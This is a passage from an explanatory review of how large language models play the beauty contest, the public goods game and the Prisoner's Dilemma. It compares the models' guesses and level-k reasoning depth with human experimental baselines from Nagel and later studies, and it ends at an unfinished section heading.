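# Strategic reasoning and cooperation of language model agents in economic games

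## The three games, their equilibria and how people play them

In experimental economics, researchers have people play small games with fixed rules, pay them according to their results and record their choices. A game in this sense is any situation where a player's result depends on the choices of others as well as their own. Game theory, the mathematics of such situations, gives exact predictions for many of these games, and researchers have documented over decades of experiments how people depart from those predictions. In the last few years, researchers have begun to run the same experiments on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

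They have two reasons. The first is that companies now let models buy and negotiate for customers, and Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, argues that a model's strategic habits then determine what the customer gets out of the deal. The second is that social scientists would like to use models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. That only works if a model's spread of choices matches the human spread, an assumption that Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, calls demanding. Whether a model plays well is a separate question from whether it plays like a person, because a model that plays better than people may be a good agent but a poor substitute for them.

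Three games recur in this work: the beauty contest, the public goods game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They can be solved with two concepts, Nash equilibrium and dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A dominant strategy is a choice at least as good as any other, whatever the other players do. A player without a dominant strategy has to predict what the others will do, and success in the beauty contest depends almost entirely on that prediction.

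### The beauty contest

In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a fixed fraction p of the average, usually 2/3, wins a prize. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 described newspaper competitions where entrants had to pick the face closest to the average preference of all entrants. In Keynes's version p is in effect 1, so everybody picking the same number is an equilibrium, whatever the number. When p is below 1, the only equilibrium is for everybody to pick 0.

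The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and a player loses nothing by ruling out every higher number, whatever the others choose. A player who believes that the others have also ruled out those numbers can conclude that the target is at most 44.4. If the player also believes that the others believe this of everyone else, the limit drops to 29.6. Each further layer of belief about others' beliefs lowers the limit again, to 19.8 and so on, and repeating this indefinitely rules out every number above 0.

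Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, gives a shorter argument that there is no other equilibrium. If some players pick positive numbers, two-thirds of the average is below the highest number picked. Whoever picked that number would have a better chance of winning with a lower one, so these choices are not an equilibrium.

Two variants change the solution slightly. If the rules allow only whole numbers, everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium in all but the smallest groups, because the target is then about 0.67, which is closer to 1 than to 0. With only two players, 0 is a dominant strategy, so a player doesn't need to predict the opponent's choice. The target is a third of the sum of the two numbers and the midpoint between them is half the sum, so the target is always closer to the lower number, which wins.

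Hardly anyone plays the equilibrium on a first try. The standard account of what people do instead is level-k reasoning, a model in which level 0 does not reason about others and each higher level best-responds to the level just below it. A level-0 player picks anything between 0 and 100, so 50 on average. A level-1 player expects that average and answers with two-thirds of it. The general formula is 50 × p^k, which for p = 2/3 gives:

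| Level | Guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 14.8 |
| Without limit | 0 |

The formula is slightly off because it ignores the player's own effect on the average. In a group of 16, a player who expects the others to average 50 should choose about 32.6, not 33.3. Nagel saw no sign that her subjects tried to correct for this. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy model, each player faces a mixture of players from all lower levels. In *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026) build a broader model with level-k at one extreme and the standard cognitive hierarchy at the other.

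Most later authors compare their models with the average first guess in Nagel's laboratory experiment. In each session, she had 15 to 18 people play four rounds in a classroom and paid the winner of each round 20 German marks, about $13. The average first guess was 36.73 in the four sessions with p = 2/3, which had 67 participants in total. Nobody chose 0, only 6% chose numbers below 10, and 10% chose numbers above 67, which cannot be the best guess whatever the others do. Almost half of the choices were close to the level-1 or level-2 guess, and between 6% and 10% were at level 3 or higher.

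The average guess was 36.73, and two-thirds of that is about 24.5. The best guess in those sessions was therefore close to level 2, and a player who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost. A low guess may come from more steps of reasoning or from a higher opinion of the opponents, and a single guess isn't enough to tell which. This matters for language models because they often guess lower than people do.

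Nagel announced the average after each round, and by the fourth round the session averages had dropped to between 3.2 and 16.7. The most common choice stayed about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average throughout, so guesses fell because that average fell. The data do not support the idea that players learned to reason more deeply. Nagel prefers a simpler explanation, that after a losing round, a player who had guessed too high tends to go lower relative to the last average, and a player who had guessed too low tends to go higher. Between 67% and 78% of the adjustments in each session fit that rule.

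Guesses also depend on who plays and how long they have to think. In 1997 three publications ran the contest for their readers, offering prizes such as two business-class flights and allowing a week or two to reply. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares the results from some 7,900 entries. The average was 18.91 in the *Financial Times*, 25.47 in the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and 22.08 in the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. In all three, guesses clustered at 33, at 22 and at the equilibrium, where the laboratory students had shown no peak. These contests were much less controlled than the laboratory experiments. Readers could talk to one another, some colluded, and the *Financial Times* illustrated the rules with an example in which 20 wins, which may have pulled entries down. Still, the human baseline ranges from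 about 19 to about 37, so whether a model that guesses 20 looks ordinary or superhuman depends on which group of people it is compared with.

Expertise helps, but most experts still miss the dominant strategy in the two-player version, which is to choose 0. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, recount an experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel in which only 10% of undergraduates chose 0, compared with 37% of the audience at economics and psychology conferences. The students averaged 36 and the professionals 22. With 18 players, the averages were 29 and 19.

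### The public goods game

In the beauty contest one player wins what the others lose, and cooperation has no place. The public goods game is about little else. Each player keeps tokens or puts them in a shared pot that is multiplied and split equally among all. In the usual version four players have 20 tokens each, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6, so that every token in it pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. That figure, 0.4, is the marginal per capita return, or MPCR: what each player gets back from one token put in the pot. A player who contributes g tokens therefore ends up with

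20 − g + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

A token in the pot costs its owner 1 and brings them back 0.4, a loss of 0.6 whatever the others do. Contributing nothing is thus a dominant strategy. Yet the same token brings the group 1.6. The outcomes follow directly:

| Who contributes all 20 tokens | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – |
| Three of four | 24 | 44 |
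| One of four | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody | – | 20 |

If all four players follow their dominant strategy, each ends with 20 instead of the 32 that was available. Economists call a game a social dilemma when what benefits the individual harms the group. With n players, this happens whenever the MPCR is between 1/n and 1 (0.25 and 1 for four players). Below that range, contributing reduces the group's total, while above it even a selfish player gains by contributing. The lone player who ends with 44 is free-riding, which means taking a share of the common gain while contributing little or nothing.

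People contribute anyway, at least at first. Teo, who uses a ten-round version of this design to benchmark models, writes that people start by contributing about half their endowment, then slowly move towards free-riding without quite reaching it. The average contribution is therefore lower than the opening one. Affonso cites a review of many experiments in which the mean contribution was 37.7% of the endowment.

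In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) studied why people give and why they stop. They had 44 students in Zurich play the four-player game once, with the same payoffs as above. Besides making an ordinary contribution, each student filled in a table stating how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. The table then decided the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so a careless entry could cost money. Because the students played only once, among strangers, they could not build a reputation by giving generously.

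Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Thirteen, about 30%, entered zero in every row, as the theory predicts for selfish players. Six raised their contributions up to about the halfway mark and then lowered them. The ordinary contributions averaged 6.7 tokens, or 33.5% of the endowment. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the giving, since every student had first answered ten questions about the payoffs correctly.

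However, only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and most of the deviations were on the low side. This is enough to explain the decline in cooperation, even in a group with no free-riders. If everybody expects the others to give what they gave last time, and contributes 80% of it (an invented figure, for illustration), a group that opens at 10 tokens gives 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and about 1.3 by the tenth.

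Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested this on 140 people, who filled in the table and also played ten rounds in groups that were reshuffled each round. Contributions fell in all six sessions. By the same classification, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free-riders, and contributions fell mainly because conditional cooperators matched others' contributions imperfectly. In the paper's simulations, contributions declined even without any free-riders. The paper also cites an older finding that contributions rose again when an experimenter restarted the game. This fits badly with the explanation that contributions fall because people need several rounds to notice that free-riding pays, since people who had learned this would have had no reason to stop free-riding after the restart.

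So a human average of, say, 38% doesn't show that players are of different types or that their behavior changes over time. A language model could produce the same average without either kind of variation.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same conflict in a simpler form, with two players who each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version common in work on language models, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first number in each cell is your payoff.

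| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives you 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. Defection is better in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium of the one-shot game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 points each.

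Standard theory predicts that both players will defect in every round of a repeated game if they know how many rounds there are, even though each can punish the other's defection in a later round. The prediction comes from backward induction, which solves a game of known length by starting from the last round and working back to the first. In round 10 of 10, no later punishment is possible, so both defect. Nothing that happens in round 9 can then affect round 10, so both defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

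Backward induction is valid, but it depends on the players' beliefs about each other far more than the one-shot argument does. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against it, a player who always defects earns 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14. A player who always cooperates earns 30, and the best possible result is 32, from cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round. Constant defection is therefore not a dominant strategy in the repeated game. It is the best reply to a player whose moves don't depend on yours, such as one who always cooperates or always defects, but not to one who reciprocates. Only the case for defecting in the final round requires no assumptions about the other player's reasoning. To rule out reciprocation in earlier rounds, backward induction must assume something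 about what the other player has worked out at each step back from the last round. In this respect it resembles the beauty contest more than the one-shot dilemma.

An uncertain end changes the theory itself. Let δ be the probability that, after any round, another one follows. Suppose that both players use grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and from then on defects for good. If both keep cooperating, each can expect 3 points now, 3 more with probability δ, 3 more with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects today gets 5 at once but at most 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth keeping up when

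3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is the gain from cheating once, and the denominator is the gap between the payoff from cheating and the payoff under punishment. With δ = 0.9, a game that lasts ten rounds on average, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14.

With milder punishment, cooperation holds only if the game is likely to last longer. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once, accept one round of retaliation and return to cooperation. That yields 5 and then 0, where steady cooperation would have yielded 3 and 3, so the player gains nothing by defecting only when δ is at least 2/3. Mutual defection in every round remains an equilibrium for any δ, because nobody gains by cooperating alone. An uncertain end therefore makes cooperation possible for selfish players, but whether they cooperate depends on what they expect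 of each other.

The human figures here are second-hand, from Affonso's summary of earlier experiments. In one-shot games people cooperate about 37% of the time, against a prediction of zero. In finitely repeated games cooperation declines, typically settling between 10% and 20% in the final round. In theory, the final round has the same incentives as a one-shot game, yet people cooperate much less in it. The figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is tentative, but we would expect such a gap if many players respond to how the other has treated them so far. The final round is a cleaner test of a player's motives than the one-shot game, because a player who cooperates in it cannot be doing so for the sake of later rounds. They may value the other's payoff, want to reciprocate, or not have thought about the end.

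### How a language model becomes a player

The researcher sends the model a message, called a prompt, containing the rules, the payoffs and a question such as which option it chooses this round. A program then reads the choice out of the model's reply. In a repeated game, the prompt also lists both sides' earlier moves, because the model otherwise has no record of them. Affonso's prompt for the Prisoner's Dilemma is typical. It states that both players get 3 points if both choose Option J and 1 point if both choose Option F, gives the payoffs for the two cases where they choose differently, says that there are 10 rounds, lists the moves so far and asks for the next one. The options are labelled with randomly varied letters instead of "cooperate" and "defect", so that the connotations of those words or a preference for a particular letter can't influence the answer.

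The other players can be, for example, fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, copies of the same model, different models, or human choices from an old experiment. In a one-shot game, the model may be given only a description of an opponent instead of a live one.

Language models generate text partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers ask each question many times in separate conversations. For the beauty contest, Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, drew 100 independent answers from each model, which they likened to a laboratory session with 100 subjects. They also checked comprehension first, as economists do with human subjects. All six models, from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 4 Sonnet in its thinking mode, answered the questions about the rules correctly and could name a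 suitable reply when told what the other players had chosen. A model that fails to reason about unknown opponents may therefore still understand the game.

A hundred answers from one model are only partly comparable to answers from 100 human subjects. Students differ in outlook and ability, and each presumably plays more or less in character. The model's answers all come from one source, and how much they vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. Teo describes simulated players as random and human players as different from one another. The same 50% cooperation rate can therefore describe two different situations, a model that cooperates in half of its replies or a population in which half of the people are cooperators.

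The equilibria above assume that players want the points. Experimenters try to make this true of people by paying them. The Zurich students earned about $21 each on average, depending on what they and their group chose. A language model is paid nothing. Its payoffs, such as 3 points for mutual cooperation, are only words in the prompt, and a model that maximises them is following an instruction, or a habit from its training, to treat those words as a goal. Experiments on language models therefore also have to find out whether the assumption holds.

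## Five models guess against students and against experts

Alekseenko and colleagues took 16 beauty contests from five published experiments with people and replaced one player with a language model. The first version of their paper tested models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For the revised version, published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in 2025, they replaced the last three with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. The numbers below come from the revised version, whose models are now more than a year old.

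Every contest was one-shot, and the opponents were hypothetical. The prompt gave the number of players (from 2 to 24), the fraction p (1/2, 2/3 or 0.7) and the statistic it applied to (the average, median or maximum of all guesses). It then described the opponents, for example as first-year economics students, the audience of a game theory conference or people experiencing anger. It didn't mention a prize. The model had to pick a whole number and explain its choice. Each model answered each prompt 50 times in separate conversations, for a total of 4,000 answers.

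The prompt told the model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. This copies the human experiments, where students played against students, but the model could take its task to be either beating a group of students or answering as a student would. The right benchmark for the first task is the target, p times the students' average, and for the second it is the average itself. The table shows both benchmarks next to each model's average guess.

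| Opponents | Human average | Target | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 18 players, p = 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, 18 players, p = 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, 18 players, p = 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
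| Game theory conference, 18 players, p = 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| First-year economics students, 2 players, p = 2/3 | 35.6 | – | 26.0 | 23.6 | 21.7 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| Economics or psychology conference, 2 players, p = 2/3 | 21.7 | – | 16.5 | 19.5 | 13.9 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

The models guessed lower than people in 28 of these 30 comparisons. The exceptions were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini against game theorists. In the first version of the paper, Llama 3.1 8B was also an exception, mostly guessing as high as people or higher. Its successor, Llama 4 Maverick, guessed lowest of all, so findings about one generation of Llama don't necessarily apply to the next.

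All five models also guessed lower against conference audiences than against first-year students. The gap was even larger when the prompt described opponents by their score on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz in which the intuitive answers are wrong. With p = 2/3, GPT-4o averaged 30.4 against low scorers and 8.6 against high scorers. All five models also guessed higher when the target was based on the highest guess instead of the average, as people do. This is sensible because half of the highest guess is more than half of the average.

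Other adjustments look less like reasoning about opponents. In the human experiment on emotions, anger made people play worse, while sadness had no detectable effect. Yet when the prompt described the opponents as sad instead of neutral, GPT-4o's average rose from 23.4 to 30.3 and Gemini's from almost 0 to 13.7. These models may generally associate sadness with poor thinking. GPT-4o also barely changed its guess when p changed. With p = 2/3, it averaged 22.0, close to the level-2 guess of 22.2. With p = 1/2, a level-2 player would guess 12.5, but GPT-4o averaged 20.4. It may guess near 22 because that number is familiar from the many published discussions of this game.

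### Guessing low and guessing well

A lower guess suggests more steps of reasoning, but the prize goes to whoever is closest to the target. Against Nagel's students, where the target was 24.5, a guess of 22 beats a guess of 18, although 18 is the "deeper" one. If a group averages 29, the target is 19.3, and 18 is nearly right. Among the *Financial Times* readers of 1997, who averaged 18.9, the winning number was about 12.6, and 18 was too high. (These sums ignore the player's own small effect on the average.)

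Among the Llama models, deeper reasoning brought guesses closer to the target only up to a point. In the contest with Nagel's students, Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of different sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The average guess was 53.0 with 1 billion parameters, 42.5 with 8 billion, 34.1 with 70 billion and 17.7 with 405 billion. Over the same range, the distance from the target shrank from 28.5 to 6.8. Alekseenko and colleagues treat size as a proxy for sophistication, which seems fair for this family. But Llama 4 Maverick guessed 2.8 and undershot the target by almost 22, a larger miss than the average student's. The small models' high guesses also fit a result in Lu's (2025) *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, where agents playing one another reasoned at levels 0 to 1, below the usual human level.

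Alekseenko and colleagues claim that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. With p = 2/3, a guess is the best reply to a belief that the others will average one and a half times that number. Nagel's students averaged 36.7, as if they expected the others to average 55. GPT-4o guessed 22.0, as if it expected them to average 33. The claim therefore holds in that contest, but largely because the students underrated each other. GPT-4o's implied forecast of 33 was much closer to the students' actual average of 36.7.

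HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, a press release about the study, goes further and states that the models often play "too smart" and lose because they expect more logic from people than people show. The table doesn't support this in general. A model that overestimates its opponents should guess below the target, but in the four contests with 18 players, 11 of the 20 model averages are below it and nine are above. Against first-year economics students, four of the five models guessed too high, as if the students were less sophisticated than they were. Three of the five also guessed too high against game theorists. Only Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low every time.

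If the models instead read the prompt as asking them to answer as students, they imitated students poorly, and their low guesses are little evidence of what they expect from people. The prompt allows both readings, so it is impossible to tell which one the models took. The evidence on losing is also indirect, because it compares average guesses rather than wins and losses in actual contests. At least one of 17 human opponents will often guess very close to the target, so even a model with a good average can lose most of the time.

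The human benchmark seems stable for this kind of student group. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports a new laboratory experiment in which initial choices were statistically indistinguishable from Nagel's three decades earlier. The models' guesses are less stable. When Alekseenko and colleagues reworded the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess against Nagel's students rose from 22.2 to 33.5, and Gemini's fell from 14.9 to 7.5. They conclude that the overall patterns survive, and most effects do keep their direction. But rewording moved some averages by as much as the differences between models, so a single average is weak evidence of how deeply a model reasons.

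### Two players and a dominant strategy

In the two-player game the target is always closer to the lower number, so a model doesn't need to predict its opponent's guess. If you guess 22 and I guess 30, the average is 26, the target is 17.3 and you win. Guessing 0 beats every positive number and ties with another 0. It is only weakly dominant, because 22 would also have beaten my 30. But 0 never does worse than another guess, and it does better than a positive guess whenever the opponent's number is equal to or lower than that guess.

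The argument fails once there is a third player. If the other two pick 30 and 60 and you pick 0, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so the player who picked 30 wins.

None of the five models played the two-player game as if it had found the dominant strategy, which is to guess 0. Against students, their averages ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.9 against the conference audience, more likely because it predicted that experts would play the equilibrium than because it had found the dominant strategy. It averaged 18.7 against students, although the dominant strategy is the same against any opponent. It also averaged 0.7 against game theorists in the 18-player game, where 0 is not dominant.

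The models' explanations support the same conclusion. In one example, GPT-4o mini assumes that students will guess around 50, takes two-thirds of that to get 33, and settles on 22. This is the standard reasoning for a large group, and it doesn't account for there being only one opponent.

How much the mistake lowers a model's winnings depends on the opponent. In Grosskopf and Nagel's human version, 37% of the conference audience chose 0. Any positive guess loses to those people, so it can win at most 63% of the time. A guess of 0 splits the prize with them and beats everyone else, for an average of 81.5% of the prize. Only 10% of the students chose 0, so against them a positive guess wins at most 90% of the time, while 0 earns an average of 95% of the prize. Guessing 5 against students is still a mistake, but it barely lowers a model's winnings.

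In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) disguised the wording of the two-player game to try to limit how much models could rely on memory of the version with many players. Their agents first predicted the opponent's guess and then chose their own. When the agents had no information about who was playing, the average guesses were 29.7 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 22.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.3 for GPT-4o mini and 11.2 for GPT-4o. Guesses were still low with the disguised wording, which counts against the idea that models guess low only because they recognise a famous puzzle. But no model ever chose 0, even when the prompt told it to act as a professor of game theory.

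Trencsenyi and colleagues conclude that Haiku came close to the human professionals. They give the professionals' average as 27.7, but the other accounts of the same experiment give 21.7. If the lower figure is used, Sonnet is closer to the professionals than Haiku is.

The same researchers ran a larger experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025). They varied the prompt in several ways and compared the models' guesses with those of 168 students and 130 experts, 23% of whom had chosen 0. With a plain prompt, Sonnet chose 0 in 2 of 100 answers. This rose to 52 of 100 when the prompt first made it answer three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person it is, and what such a person should do. When it also had to predict the opponent's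 guess before choosing, the number fell to 8.

That drop makes sense, since a dominant strategy requires no prediction, and asking for one directs attention to the wrong problem. The long descriptions of opponents in the prompts of Alekseenko and colleagues may have had a similar effect, although nobody seems to have tested this. So "models fail to find the dominant strategy" is too strong even for early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce the right number, but whether it did depended heavily on how the question was worded. However, some of those 52 zeros may be memorised from the larger game, whose equilibrium is also zero.

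Trencsenyi and colleagues also moved the range of guesses from 0–100 to 100–200. Sonnet gave more invalid answers than the smaller Haiku, and the authors suspect that the larger model relies more on what it has memorised. The invalid answers are decent evidence for this, but the comparison of guesses across the two ranges is harder to interpret. The authors subtracted 100 from the new guesses and treated any difference from the old ones as a failure to generalise. But a competent player's guesses could also differ, because the move changes the game for a level-k player. Random guesses now average 150, and two-thirds of that is 100, the lowest number allowed. A level-1 player should therefore guess 100 in the new range, which becomes 0 after the subtraction, but 33 in the original range.

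The agents' guesses were also distributed differently from human guesses, which makes the agents weaker substitutes for human subjects. In one configuration, Haiku matched the average human reasoning level almost perfectly. But even in the closest of the 24 configurations, the agents' guesses would have to move by about 14 points on average to match the human distribution. Human guesses were scattered over the whole range, with a standard deviation of 28, and adjusting the average cannot reproduce that spread.

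### Newer models against people

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, ran a simpler experiment that didn't tell the models to be one of the students. It had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the 2/3 game against humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". Twenty-one guessed clearly lower against AI, with a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI opponents.

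A guess of 20 implies a human average of about 30, which is below Nagel's 36.7, above the newspaper readers' 19 to 25, and almost exactly the average for first-year economists in groups of 18. These models don't seem to overestimate people much, if at all. Kim interprets the gap between human and AI opponents as a sign of self-awareness, but a prediction that AI systems play closer to the equilibrium is enough to produce it. Human players make the same kind of adjustment when they guess lower against game theorists, and that isn't considered a sign of self-awareness.

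Four of the weaker models each gave the same median guess against every group of opponents: 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 33 for Claude 3 Haiku, 22 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0 for GPT-4.1 nano. The first three are the textbook guesses for levels 0, 1 and 2. With a target of 24.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku would win among the four. GPT-4.1 nano's equilibrium guess of 0 would be only slightly closer to the target than 50, the guess of a player who doesn't reason about others at all.

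People adjust to AI opponents too. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports a paid laboratory experiment in which subjects guessed lower against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose 0. The subjects who chose 0 cited the models' reasoning ability and, to the researchers' surprise, their willingness to cooperate. If the models expect to face humans and guess around 20, these subjects overestimate their opponents.

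Counting wins is a more direct test than comparing averages. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) entered models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro into recorded 2/3 contests between people and measured the share of sessions that each model won. After each round, the players learned whether they had won. A win rate is hard to interpret without the group size, because picking a winner at random would give each player 20% in a group of five and less than 6% in a group of 18. A model that wins a fifth of its sessions could therefore be average or very good. The benchmark also tests how well models predict what people do in games and surveys. General-purpose models predicted the average more accurately than models trained on behavioural data, but they underestimated how much people differ.

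## How many steps ahead models reason in three guessing games

An average guess of 22 can come from level-2 players, from a mixture of deeper and shallower ones, or from players repeating a memorised number. Kader and Lee therefore estimated depth from the full spread of each model's answers, and used three games instead of one. Their October 2025 paper compares three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with three reasoning models (OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). Reasoning models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The newest of the six models dates from May 2025.

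In the basic version of the beauty contest, 11 players each try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Each variant changes one rule: the multiplier p is 1/2 or 4/3 instead of 2/3, there are only two players, the number of players isn't given, or the median replaces the average. Each model answered each version 100 times. It was prompted to act as a human decision maker playing against other humans. The prompt included worked examples of who would win but didn't mention a prize.

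### Turning guesses into steps

Kader and Lee estimated depth in two ways. The first uses level-k reasoning and assumes six types of player: levels 0 to 4 and a type that plays the equilibrium. Level 0 picks any whole number from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and the other types aim at their textbook guesses, which go down to 9.9 for level 4. Real answers rarely fall exactly on these numbers, so every type above level 0 can miss its number by a random error. The probability of a guess y is then

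P(y) = f₀/101 + f₁·h(y − 33.3) + f₂·h(y − 22.2) + … + f∞·h(y − 0),

where each f is the share of one type and h is a bell-shaped curve for the error. A program searches for the shares that make the 100 answers most probable. If 60 answers lie close to 22 and 40 lie close to 33, it will find about 60% level 2 and 40% level 1.

The second way uses the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players expect the others to be spread over all the lower steps. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of step k is

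f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

and τ (tau) is the average number of steps. Suppose that τ is 1.5. Steps 0 and 1 then occur in the ratio 1 to 1.5, so a step-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. Step-0 players average 50 and step-1 players guess 33.3, which gives an expected average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40. The step-2 player guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7, where a level-2 player would guess 22.2.

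Further steps change the guess little. With τ = 1.5, a step-3 player guesses 23.9, and no number of steps brings the guess below 22, because the player always expects some of the others not to reason at all. Steps and levels are therefore on different scales. Even with τ = 4.42, the highest value in the basic contest, a step-4 player guesses 16.0, while a level-4 player guesses 9.9.

For a language model, τ only summarises how its 100 answers are distributed. It doesn't mean that the model holds any such belief about its opponents.

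### Small changes to the beauty contest

The table gives the estimates of τ. The human estimates come from several earlier experiments with different groups of people, so they may differ between games because of the people as much as the rules.

| | Basic (p = 2/3) | p = 1/2 | p = 4/3 | Two players | Number of players unstated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
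| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 2.22 | 2.46 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 3.01 | 2.46 |

Kader and Lee conclude that strategic reasoning emerged with reasoning models. Scores in the basic game don't separate the two kinds of model cleanly, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, and GPT-4 scored almost the same. The variants support the claim better, since the weakest reasoning model scored higher than the strongest standard one with p = 1/2, with two players and with the number of players unstated.

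The human estimate of 0.00 in the basic game is implausible. Almost half of Nagel's students, whose guesses it is based on, guessed close to level 1 or level 2, so they were clearly not guessing at random. The Poisson model apparently fits their guesses badly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 1.09. Comparing the raw guesses avoids this problem, and GPT-4 and all three reasoning models guessed closer to the equilibrium than the students did. Kader and Lee's summary that standard models consistently reason worse than people therefore doesn't hold for GPT-4 in the best-known version of the game.

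The column with the number of players unstated tells us the most about how reliable the estimates are. The level-k and cognitive hierarchy predictions are the same whether or not the prompt mentions 11 players, and both versions of the prompt used the same worked examples. Yet all six estimates fell when the number was omitted, and those for GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by more than one and a half steps. The confidence intervals don't capture this sensitivity to the prompt, because they measure only how consistently a model answers one prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's interval in the basic game runs from 2.87 to 2.87 because its 100 answers were nearly identical, so resampling them always gives the same result.

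In the two-player game, o1-preview almost always played the dominant strategy of 0, which none of the five models tested by Alekseenko and colleagues had found. The prompt may have helped, since the lower number wins in both of its worked examples. But the other five models were given the same examples and mostly didn't find the strategy. Memory of the larger game's equilibrium doesn't explain the result either, because o1-preview chose 0 much less consistently with 11 players.

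When p is 4/3, the target lies above the average, so each step of reasoning raises the guess, from 50 to 66.7, then to 88.9 and then to the limit of 100. Five of the six models scored zero. Kader and Lee suggest this is because the training text mostly covers versions in which guesses go down. That is plausible, but people also scored only 0.36, so this version may be less intuitive.

### Ten rounds against copies

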